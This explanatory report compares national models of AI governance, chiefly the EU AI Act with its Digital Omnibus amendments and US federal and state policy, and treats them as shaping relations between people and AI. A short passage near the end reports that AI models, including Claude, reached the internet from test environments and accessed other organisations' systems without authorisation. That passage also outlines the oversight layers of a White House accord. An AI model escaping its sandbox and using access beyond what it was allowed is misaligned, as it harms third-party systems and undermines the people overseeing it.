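# National models of AI governance and the long-term relations between people and AI

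## What national models of AI governance are and how they bear on human-AI relations

A national model of AI governance is the set of laws, institutions, funding, standards and voluntary guidance that a country or the European Union uses to govern artificial intelligence. The usual aim is trustworthy AI, meaning AI that deserves trust because it is lawful, safe and accountable. This is different from AI that people do trust, because people can misjudge a system. Governments pursue this aim in different ways. The European Union sets legal duties for AI products. The United States relies more on companies, voluntary commitments and state laws. China directs the industry and registers AI services. Countries such as Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and India combine promotion of AI with guidance and testing.

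Each model also shapes the human-AI relation, the standing arrangement between people and AI systems. This arrangement covers who makes decisions, what roles AI may fill, what legal status AI has, and who controls it. Much of this shaping happens through rules that look like ordinary product regulation.

### One companion in three cities

Suppose a company offers the same AI companion to fifteen-year-olds in Paris, Shanghai and Sacramento. An AI companion is a service that imitates a person to provide continuing emotional interaction.

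In Paris the main law is the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024. It prohibits certain manipulative or exploitative practices, but Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the Act's drafters did not have in mind people who form relationships with chatbots. On 17 September 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to go further with a KIDS Act. A provider (the company that develops an AI system or puts it on the market) would have to ensure that companions open to minors have no features that simulate a personal relationship in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The duty would also apply to general chatbots. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that chatbots could no longer act as human friends to underage users, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop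 amicaux*. The proposal is market law as well as child protection, since the Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* also lists upholding the digital single market among its purposes.

In Shanghai, the same app is a public-facing generative AI service. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules that apply to it. Rules from 2023 give its provider duties over training data, security assessment, user protection and content. Since September 2025, further measures have required labels on specified synthetic material. The state therefore has a say in what the companion may talk about.

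Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI statute. Federal agencies can use powers they hold under other laws, and the states supply many of the binding rules for particular uses of AI. This teenager's protections in Sacramento therefore depend a good deal on the California legislature, and a cousin in Reno, Nevada, may live under different rules.

An ordinary safety inspection of an AI app would check for leaked data and dangerous advice. The draft KIDS Act also raises the question of whether a machine may present itself to a child as a friend at all. Roeingh calls this a shift from regulating what AI says to children towards regulating how companies design it to interact with them, and doubts that anyone yet knows how to test for a dependency that may take a long time to appear. A government that makes no rule on this is choosing to let companies decide whether and how their products act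 as children's friends.

### A portfolio of instruments

None of the three teenagers lives under a single AI law. Prabhakar and colleagues treat a national model as a portfolio of instruments because each kind does a different job. A statute can create a duty and leave the details to later rules. A strategy can provide funding without giving anyone an enforceable right. Guidance can describe a practice more fully than any statute, but a company that ignores it faces no penalty. A reader who looked only at South Korea's main AI law, the AI Basic Act, would miss the rights over automated decisions, which come from the separate Personal Information Protection Act.

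The World Bank sorts regulatory instruments into four kinds: self-governance by industry, soft law (official norms without legal force), regulatory sandboxes (in which companies try out a system under controlled conditions before wider release), and hard law. A country's portfolio usually combines several of these with budgets and institutions, which the list leaves out.

Organisations have a legal duty to follow binding rules but can choose whether to follow voluntary ones. Binding rules are often not strict. Japan's AI Promotion Act is a statute, fully in force since September 2025, but it contains no fines or criminal penalties for private companies. The government can request information, issue guidance and disclose noncompliance. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework has no legal force, but it covers internal governance, human involvement and communication with users in considerable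 detail.

Rules also differ in when they apply. A company must meet before-the-fact rules before it releases a system, while after-the-fact rules work through liability and enforcement once harm has occurred. The EU relies on before-the-fact rules for high-risk systems, which carry extra legal duties because of their use in areas such as hiring or policing. Providers of these systems must manage risks, document the system and provide for human oversight. Under after-the-fact rules, the company releases first, and somebody else has to notice the harm and prove it. This approach costs companies less for the many products that turn out harmless. It works badly when harm is slow to develop or hard to trace, and both are probably true of emotional dependency.

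The two distinctions are independent of each other. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing and reporting scheme, lets a company check its claims in advance but does not require it to. India's nonbinding guidelines of November 2025 propose a database of incidents, which would record harm after it happens and carry no penalty of its own. It is therefore too simple to say that the EU regulates and others do not, even without comparing the content of the rules.

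### Four parts of the human-AI relation

The question of who decides arises whenever an AI system contributes to a decision about a person, such as one on a benefit claim or a job application. Human oversight is the duty or practice of having the system monitored by a person who can correct or stop it. For oversight to work, the institution must specify who reviews the output and who can override it. This is harder with AI agents, which use tools to plan and carry out several steps with little human intervention, because they can change something in an outside system before anyone has reviewed the action.

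The roles AI may fill in a person's life include assistant, tutor, therapist, manager and "girlfriend". Companies already sell AI for several of these roles, and a government can permit a role, restrict it by age or attach conditions to it.

All the duties described above fall on companies and public bodies, not on AI systems. A legislature could change that by granting AI systems legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights or duties, as people and companies do. It could also rule out personhood in advance.

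A government can have a strategy for AI systems it has little control over, because control depends on ownership, chips and servers as well as law. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) compare policy and regulatory documents with the positions that 47 countries and territories hold in a supply chain of 14 layers and 137 elements. The 117 documents come from most of those countries and territories, the EU and the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development). Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine positions in the chain, but only one involves operations in Switzerland itself. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, while Vietnam hosts operations in four, including the assembly and testing of semiconductors. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link is enough to establish government control. They also find that policies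 tend to name familiar end products, such as large language models, and omit the materials, packaging and networking hardware behind them.

These parts can vary independently. For example, a country might require a human signature on every automated welfare decision while foreign firms own the model, the chips and the cloud service. A person would then be in charge of each decision, but no one in the country would control the system behind it.

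### Why a relation is more than a level of risk

Regulators often sort AI by risk. This suits many products, but for AI companions it leaves out what people expect of a relationship, which research on human relationships helps to describe. Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025), in *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, observe that people expect different things of a friend, a boss and a stranger. They call these expectations relational norms and describe them with four functions. Hierarchy means one side has authority over the other. Care means meeting someone's basic needs without asking for a return. Transaction means keeping track of benefits so that the exchange stays fair. Mating covers sex and finding and keeping an intimate partner.

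Each type of relationship has its own profile across the four functions. In earlier work that Reinecke and colleagues build on, a representative sample of Americans judged that siblings should show strong care, little transaction or hierarchy, and no mating at all. They expected less care and more hierarchy and transaction between a boss and an employee. These profiles also predicted moral judgements on new cases, and did so better than genetic relatedness, social closeness or interdependence. People thought it worse to refuse a reasonable order in relationships with strong hierarchy norms, and worse to neglect someone's emotional needs in those with strong care norms.

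A company could sell the same language model as a homework tutor, a friend and a romantic partner. The chance of a factual error or a data leak might be the same in all three roles. But a tutor may reasonably correct and grade a fifteen-year-old, a friend who did so would be odd, and a romantic partner should not be offered to that age group at all. Reinecke and colleagues make a similar point about privacy, which requires different things of an AI therapist and an AI work assistant. They argue that rules built on general principles such as transparency, safety and privacy do not yet account for such differences.

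The criticism is partly unfair to the EU, whose high-risk category does depend on where a system is used. For example, the EU treats a hiring tool differently from a music recommender. But the category is based on how much harm a use could do, and it has no obvious way to account for a service that works properly but may still be wrong for its role.

This research is of limited use to lawmakers. The findings about siblings and bosses concern relations between humans, and for AI, Reinecke and colleagues offer a research plan with no results yet. They assume that AI systems are not sentient and so have no needs, which means care can go only from the AI to the person. Transaction is also unusual here, because the company is a third party to the friendship and gets the money. Knowing what people expect does not settle what the law should allow, and one American sample is weak evidence for rules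 in Shanghai. If expectations differ between cultures, some differences between national models may be reasonable.

Such arrangements may also persist after the reasons for them have gone. Path dependence means that earlier choices affect how difficult or likely later ones are. For example, a country whose teenagers grow up with AI friends will find it harder to ban AI friends than a country that never allowed them. Lock-in is path dependence so strong that an arrangement lasts a very long time and is very hard to reverse.

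### Comparing the models

"AI regulation" is hard to compare across countries because the phrase covers such different efforts. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) places government frameworks on a spectrum, with the United Kingdom's "pro-innovation approach", which then had no binding requirements or AI bill, at one end and the EU's AI Act at the other. Commentators have usually dealt with this variety by describing three models: an innovation-led America, a regulation-led Europe and a state-led China. They then treat other countries as variants of one of these.

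Variations on this scheme remain in use. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre on regulation, maps the United States, China, the "middle powers" and the EU to advise the EU on its options. Gasser's *Governing AI With Intelligence* (2024) instead places countries on two axes, one running from hard to soft law and the other from rules for all sectors to rules for single sectors. Such maps go out of date quickly. Gasser's account of the United States centred on President Biden's executive order on AI, which the next administration revoked in January 2025.

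Antoine and Chalmers argue in *How countries write their AI futures* that the labels for the three poles do not describe the same kind of thing. "American innovation" is about what AI should deliver, "European regulation" is about how to govern it, and "Chinese state-led development" is about both. To separate aims from governance, they took the most recent flagship AI strategy of each of 56 countries and scored it on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scores depend more on meaning than on keywords, so two strategies can score similarly despite using different vocabulary. The researchers then used a clustering procedure to group countries with similar profiles.

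| Cluster found by Antoine and Chalmers | Some of the countries in it |
|---|---|
| Balanced (Ethics + Regulation), the largest | France, Germany, Canada, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Growth-oriented (Climate + Data) | United States, Britain, Australia, Austria, Italy, Sweden, Brazil, Bangladesh |
| Balanced (Economic + Public) | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia, Greece, Argentina |
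| Low-salience (Ethics + Regulation) | Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

The clusters do not match the three blocs. EU members appear in all four, and China's cluster includes India and Japan, which are not regarded as followers of a Chinese model. Antoine and Chalmers conclude that the three-pole account will mislead anyone who uses it to predict how regulation will develop.

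That last step seems too strong, because a strategy shows what a government wants to emphasise rather than what the law requires of companies. Austria and Germany are in different clusters, yet a firm selling a hiring tool in Vienna has the same AI Act duties as one in Berlin. China and Japan share a cluster, although China requires providers to undergo security assessments and Japan's statute has no fines. The study is good evidence that countries do not fall into three camps in what they want from AI, but the old scheme is still of some use for describing binding law, at least in Europe.

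The clusters also depend on choices the researchers made. For the United States they used the 2025 Action Plan, and they acknowledge that the legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere on the map. The method of analysis matters too. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, describes a test in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle applied four methods of reading documents with language models to 63 United Nations texts. They found no technical criterion for choosing among the four, so the choice requires human judgement. The selection of texts can also skew results. MIT's *AI Governance Map* covers about 1,000 documents, mostly American and mostly federal, and includes a warning against treating its patterns as representative of the world.

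Counting actual rules avoids some of these problems. Digital Policy Alert, an independent repository, monitors over 60 jurisdictions and links each finding to an official source (Buza and Taha, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). *The Anatomy of AI Rules* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) reports that the repository documented over 600 regulatory developments aimed at AI providers between January 2023 and June 2024, more than one every working day. It also compares how different countries' rules put the OECD's AI Principles into practice. Giardini and Fritz write that governments often share aims such as safety and transparency, but need a common factual base to turn that agreement into national rules. However, a duty to label a synthetic image might add as much to a count of rules as a ban on a whole practice.

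Prabhakar and colleagues try to grade content instead. Their framework covers China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, with policy information current to 15 August 2026. An evaluator first fixes the list of official instruments and a cutoff date. The evaluator then scores narrow questions from 1 (a defined search finds no provision) to 5 (the provision is fully specified), citing the text behind each score. If the evidence does not allow a judgement, the question is marked "not scorable", so that a government does not lose points just because its documents are hard to find or translate.

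The questions are grouped under 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, the rights of users, and social and economic benefit. Each category carries 20% of the total by default, divided equally among its criteria. Since feasibility has six criteria and user rights only four, enforceability counts for about 3.3% of the final score and privacy for 5%. Prabhakar and colleagues present equal weighting as a transparent baseline and do not claim that every question matters equally. Still, the default weights favor a country with strong privacy provisions and weak enforcement.

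The eight jurisdictions have not yet been scored in full. Legal force is the only item worked through so far, and counting only the named AI instruments, the EU and South Korea would receive a 5 and Singapore a 2. These scores don't measure which guidance is better or which companies follow it. Unless an evaluator declares a wider scope, the scoring also leaves out subnational law, which in the United States includes the state rules that matter most to the teenager in Sacramento.

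A high score would show that a government has written clear and complete provisions, but a well-drafted law can score high even if officials barely enforce it. A government can score low even when companies obey its informal guidance, because that guidance gives an evaluator little to cite. To find out whether any portfolio makes AI safer, Prabhakar and colleagues would compare the scores with enforcement actions, compliance records and incident data over several years. They would also need a research design that can separate the policy's effect from everything else that changed over that period.

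## The European Union: rights protected through product rules

The European Union regulates AI much as it regulates lifts, toys and medical devices. A company has to show that its product meets legal requirements before selling it, and inspectors can order it off the market afterwards. The AI Act is unusual because its requirements protect fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment, as well as health and physical safety.

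The EU protects rights through product rules because it has no general power to make laws about human rights. It can, however, align national laws under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union so that goods and services can cross borders, and the AI Act rests mainly on that article. Article 1 of the Act, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists improving the internal market as the first purpose, followed by protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

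### The supporters' case

Supporters of the European model would put the rights first. In the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, Xiaotong Sun traces the model to a commitment to dignity, equality and privacy. On this view, a right is more than a benefit to be weighed against others. A system that scored citizens on their behaviour might make public services cheaper, but that would be no reason to allow it.

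People also find it hard to defend their rights alone. Someone rejected for a job by an AI system usually cannot see how it reached the result, and may not know that AI was involved. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that people in this position cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions, so the companies that use AI escape proper scrutiny. Being able to sue afterwards is of little use to them. It makes more sense to put the burden on the company before the system reaches anyone.

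The market argument also supports a common EU minimum. Employers cannot easily tell a carefully tested hiring tool from a carelessly made one, which is cheaper to produce, so a careful company loses sales when there is no legal minimum. If each of the 27 member states set its own, the company would have to show that its tool met every one of them.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act applies to any provider that sells in the EU, wherever it is based, and to foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output. This reach is one source of the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. The Act does not cover military, defence or national security uses, systems made only for scientific research, or individuals' personal use of AI.

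Some practices are illegal whatever safeguards a company offers. The Act bans AI that manipulates people, or exploits their age, disability or poverty, in ways that distort their behaviour and cause significant harm. It also bans social scoring that leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or in an unrelated context, predictions of crime from a person's profile alone, and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, but there are substantial exceptions for finding missing people, preventing imminent threats to life, and locating suspects in serious crimes. A judge or independent authority must approve each use in advance, although in urgent cases the police may start first if they request approval within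 24 hours.

High-risk systems are legal but subject to the heaviest duties. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because it falls within one of eight sensitive areas listed in an annex, which include employment. A provider in one of those areas can avoid this classification by showing that its system poses no significant risk, but it must document that assessment and register the system.

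Transparency duties cover a much wider range of products. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and companies have had to label deepfakes and put machine-readable marks on synthetic content. More than 180 organisations have signed a code of practice on how to do this, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

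The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The most advanced models may also pose systemic risk, which the Act defines as risk that is specific to their high-impact capabilities and can spread widely through the products built on them. Providers of these models must notify the Commission, then assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with biological weapons.

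A Code of Practice, published in July 2025 after nearly 1,000 participants worked on it, turns these general duties into concrete steps. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The code is voluntary, and following it does not give a company a legal presumption that it complies with the Act. A provider of a high-risk system does gain that presumption if it follows harmonised standards, which are technical specifications from European standards bodies. The provider is then assumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover unless someone shows otherwise.

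Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities. The limit is normally the higher of the two figures, but for smaller companies it is the lower.

The Commission's AI Office alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It also supervises most AI systems built on their provider's own model, and AI systems within very large platforms and search engines. When supervising these systems, it can enter premises, copy records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. National authorities handle nearly everything else, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

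### One hiring tool, from design to complaint

Suppose that in 2028 a company in Tallinn launches a tool that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain in Lyon buys it. The Tallinn company is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer.

The provider first works out which category its tool belongs to. The European Commission's *Employment* page lists automated matching and ranking tools as examples of high-risk systems. Having a manager make the final choice does not exempt the tool. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, reports that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision. The no-significant-risk exception does not apply either. The European Commission rules it out in a similar case because the system's recommendations directly affect which candidates reach employers.

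When designing the tool, the provider has to manage risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and make human oversight possible. It may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. If the tool runs on another company's language model, the two companies need a written agreement on what information and technical access the provider will get.

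Before selling the tool, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, draw up a declaration, attach the CE mark and register the system. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists these duties. Providers of hiring tools carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Of the systems on the sensitive-use list, only biometric ones can currently need an outside assessor. As a result, officials might not look closely at the Tallinn tool until something has gone wrong.

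The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the supermarket's own duties. The supermarket must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool. If it also uses the tool for internal promotions, it must first inform the workers concerned and their representatives. If it has reason to think that the tool presents a risk, it must suspend its use and alert the provider and the authorities.

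Suppose the tool ranks a qualified cashier near the bottom and the supermarket rejects her. *Article 86*, reproduced in *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, entitles her to a clear explanation from the supermarket of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision, if the rejection significantly affects her and she believes it harmed her rights. She can also complain to a French market surveillance authority. An equality body that takes up her case can obtain the tool's documentation through that authority.

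The path would be less direct if the Tallinn company had also developed the underlying model. The AI Office would then supervise the provider while French officials still supervised the supermarket, and the cashier could hardly know in advance whether the provider or the supermarket had made the mistake.

### The Digital Omnibus and the duties in force today

The example is set in 2028 because the duties on hiring tools do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems inside regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up their authorities.

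| Duties | Start date |
|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency about chatbots and synthetic content | 2 August 2026, with machine-readable marking by older systems from 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on "nudification" and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
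| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement also enlarges the exemption for high-risk systems already on the market at the new start date. These systems do not have to comply until their design changes significantly, and providers can keep selling new copies of the same model. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules for years, while a rival launched a month later would have to comply immediately. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

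Other, less prominent parts of the Omnibus also loosen the Act. Companies no longer have to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff; they only have to take measures that support it. The Omnibus also moves AI in machinery from the Act's main regime to machinery law, to which the Commission must add matching safety requirements.

The Omnibus made the Act stricter in one respect. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, banned AI that makes realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to make such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The second condition matters more because it covers general image generators whose makers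 never advertised this use. The Act excludes personal use, so the ban does not apply to a teenager who makes such an image of a classmate at home, and any prosecution would fall under criminal law.

On the day the ban began, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services. It made these requests under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The next day, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but it makes sense to start with the app stores, because Apple and Google have offices and assets in Europe and the operator of a nudification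 site may have neither.

Enforcement of the AI Act itself has so far consisted mostly of conversation. Until August 2026 the AI Office could deal with model providers only informally. It can now demand information, examine models, order changes, fine providers or have models withdrawn. Yet the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the first tool of choice, with formal powers to be used if they fail. Neither the Commission's August announcement nor its December one reports a fine under the Act. Four months is early for a fine, and regulators may well get more information from a handful of large developers by asking than by using formal powers. But outsiders have little way of telling whether the dialogues are productive.

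### Who compensates the person harmed

Fines go to the public budget, so someone who suffers harm needs a different law to get money. The EU planned two.

The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It gave member states until 9 December 2026 to change their national laws, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

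The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. A teenager whose companion app contributes to a diagnosed illness might therefore have a claim, but the rejected cashier would not.

The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, could have helped the cashier. It would have made it easier to sue over a company's fault, including in cases of discrimination, by letting courts order disclosure of evidence and presume that the fault had led to the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The cashier must therefore rely on national liability rules and EU equality law. Equality law requires an employer to disprove discrimination, but only after the applicant has found and presented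 facts that suggest it.

The EU model makes it easier to get compensation for fire damage to a kitchen than for an unlawful rejection, which is awkward for a model presented as protecting rights.

### Cost, standards, enforcement and change

The most common complaint about the Act is that it costs too much and drives innovation elsewhere. EU lawmakers conceded part of this in the Omnibus, stating that delays to standards and national authorities made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". The University of Turku reports that the Commission projected its wider reform package would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure is a forecast by the body proposing the reform, and it includes savings from changes to privacy and cybersecurity law, so it is weak evidence of what the AI Act costs.

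Defenders reply that the burden falls on a limited group. Research before release is exempt, and a company whose system is not high-risk has few duties. Small firms can use simplified documentation, and the Omnibus extends this relief to somewhat larger ones. This seems right, but a start-up whose only product is a hiring tool still has to meet the high-risk duties. The repeated changes have also left companies that spent money early to prepare for August 2026 worse off than competitors that waited.

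The dependence on standards is a more serious problem. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working in ten areas, but according to the University of Turku's account, in early 2026 the standards seemed unlikely to be complete before late that year. Critics cited in the account say that the process is opaque and that well-resourced technology companies could capture it. A technical committee may also end up deciding how much a hiring tool's rankings of men and women are allowed to differ, which is partly a question about equality.

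The Omnibus allows more time for the standards, and the Commission can issue its own "common specifications" if they remain late. Both are reasonable responses to the delay, but they do less to address capture. The new dates are also fixed, so lawmakers would have to amend the Act again if the standards missed them.

A third worry is that the 27 member states will enforce the AI Act differently. *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) maps national AI laws and bills since 2021 and finds that more than half of them apply the AI Act. Schrepel concludes that national enforcement now tests the single market more than national rules do. To address this, the Omnibus gives the AI Office more systems to supervise. A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the Office's supervision can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

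This centralisation helps most with the largest developers. National authorities still supervise most employers and companies like the one in Tallinn, which has a specialised tool built on someone else's model. If one country has twenty trained inspectors and another has two, applicants in the second have weaker rights in practice under the same Act. The promise to fund the AI Office adequately also depends on the EU's budget procedure.

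The most fundamental objection is to treating an AI system as a product like a lift, which is finished when it leaves the factory. An AI system may change every few weeks, and the company that supplies the underlying model can alter the system's behaviour even if the provider doesn't change its own code. A conformity assessment therefore describes the system only as it was when it was assessed.

The Act addresses some of this. Providers must monitor their systems after sale and correct problems. If an unplanned change affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, the Act treats it as a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment. The duties on the most advanced models also continue after release. The Product Liability Directive suits changing software even better, since it can hold a manufacturer liable for a harmful update or for failing to supply a needed security update.

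These rules work only if somebody notices that a change matters, and the provider is usually the first to judge. The exemption for older systems also gives companies a reason not to improve them. A company can keep an old hiring tool exempt by leaving its design alone, but takes on the full set of high-risk duties if it improves the tool significantly, perhaps to reduce its bias.

### AI as a supervised product

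This model assumes that an AI system is a thing with a maker and a purpose, that somebody is in charge of it while it works, and that an authority can have it switched off. The Act's definition of "recall" includes disabling a system already in use. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them (Article 14), and deployers must supply those people. The system itself has no rights or duties under this model.

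This suits the supermarket, which has managers to oversee the system and a reason to keep records, but it works rather badly for the fifteen-year-old in Paris. She is not a deployer, because her use is personal, so no one has to appoint a competent person to oversee her AI companion. Under the Act as it stands, the provider must tell her that she is talking to a machine and must avoid manipulation or exploitation that causes significant harm. The proposed KIDS Act tries to fill this gap with another product rule, which governs the features a companion may have.

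AI agents pose a different problem for the model. The Act's high-risk rules depend heavily on the purpose that the provider declares, but agents may take on tasks that the provider never specified. The Omnibus mentions agents in a list of codes that describe what each assessment body is competent to examine. It places "agentic AI" in the last category, among other emerging technologies that no other code covers.

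## The United States: company-led development, voluntary commitments and state laws

Companies in the United States can release most AI systems without federal approval, including frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The binding rules come from the states, older federal laws and the courts. The White House has also negotiated a set of promises with the largest developers.

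### The case for waiting

The argument for this model starts from how little anyone knows about AI's future. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, ChatGPT did not exist, and lawmakers had to add the rules on general-purpose models later. They have since postponed the duties for high-risk systems. An American sceptic would say that nobody could have written good rules in 2021, and that nobody can now. A rule based on a wrong guess also does harm that is hard to see, since nobody can count the products it kept companies from building.

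On this view, mistakes by companies are easier to correct. A company whose chatbot misleads customers loses some of them to a rival and may have to pay damages to others. A court looks at an injury that has already happened, so it does not need to predict one. Liability also puts the cost of harm on the party that knows the system best, and leaves that party to find the cheapest way to prevent it.

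States can also experiment with policy. Justice Louis Brandeis argued in 1932 that one state could do this without risk to the rest of the country. If Colorado passes a bad AI law, people in the other 49 states can learn from it with little harm to themselves.

Another argument is based on international competition. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats winning the AI race as a national security and economic imperative. If hospitals and banks around the world rely on American models, American decisions about what those models record or refuse to do will apply there too. But the companies gain this influence first, and the government shares in it only as far as it has power over them.

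The Trump administration accepts most of this argument except the part about the states, and it has spent much of the past year trying to stop them from experimenting.

### Federal policy from 2023 to mid-2026

President Biden's administration began with voluntary commitments from companies. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), companies agreed, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find weaknesses. They intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

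Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, added a legal duty for developers of the largest AI models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supply, and applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He needed no vote in Congress, because an executive order is a president's direction to federal agencies and a later president can revoke it.

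The Action Plan followed in July. Its three pillars were innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). A separate order that month barred the federal government from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas". Although the administration opposes regulating AI, it was willing to use its position as a customer to influence models' output.

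In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose part of their federal broadband money. The order singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, on the ground that the law might force AI models to give false answers.

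The legislative framework of March 2026 recommended that Congress use preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, to stop states from regulating AI development or penalising developers for what other people do unlawfully with their models. States would keep their general laws on fraud and child protection, their control over where data centres go, and the power to decide how their own agencies use AI. The framework opposed creating a new federal AI regulator.

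By then the administration was instead worried that new models were becoming good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It drafted an order to give the government early access to them. Trump postponed the signing ceremony in May because he was concerned that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, Newsday reported, and signed a version less than two weeks later, on 2 June. An earlier draft had called for 90 days of access before release. The final version called for about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

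The two sides of this dispute disagreed more about timing than about the government's power. Participation is voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gains no authority to approve or block a launch. The order's firm duties fall on agencies, which are to develop classified benchmarks for AI models, according to the summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. A company can still decline to hand over a model that an agency wants to test.

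Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) notes that the order also encourages developers to give early access to certain operators of critical infrastructure. This may be its most useful part, because a power company that learns what a model can break has a few weeks to make repairs before attackers get the same model. Ninety days would have allowed more repairs, but that is a long time to delay a product when rivals release new models within weeks of each other. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) favors speed and says that the goal is to have the best and safest technology "deployed rapidly".

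### What the six companies promised

Over the summer, several developers disclosed that their models had accessed systems they should not have. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents.

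The federal response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order issued the same day that replaces "AI" with the new term in government usage.

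Mascellino describes four layers of control that the Accord sets out for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
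- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

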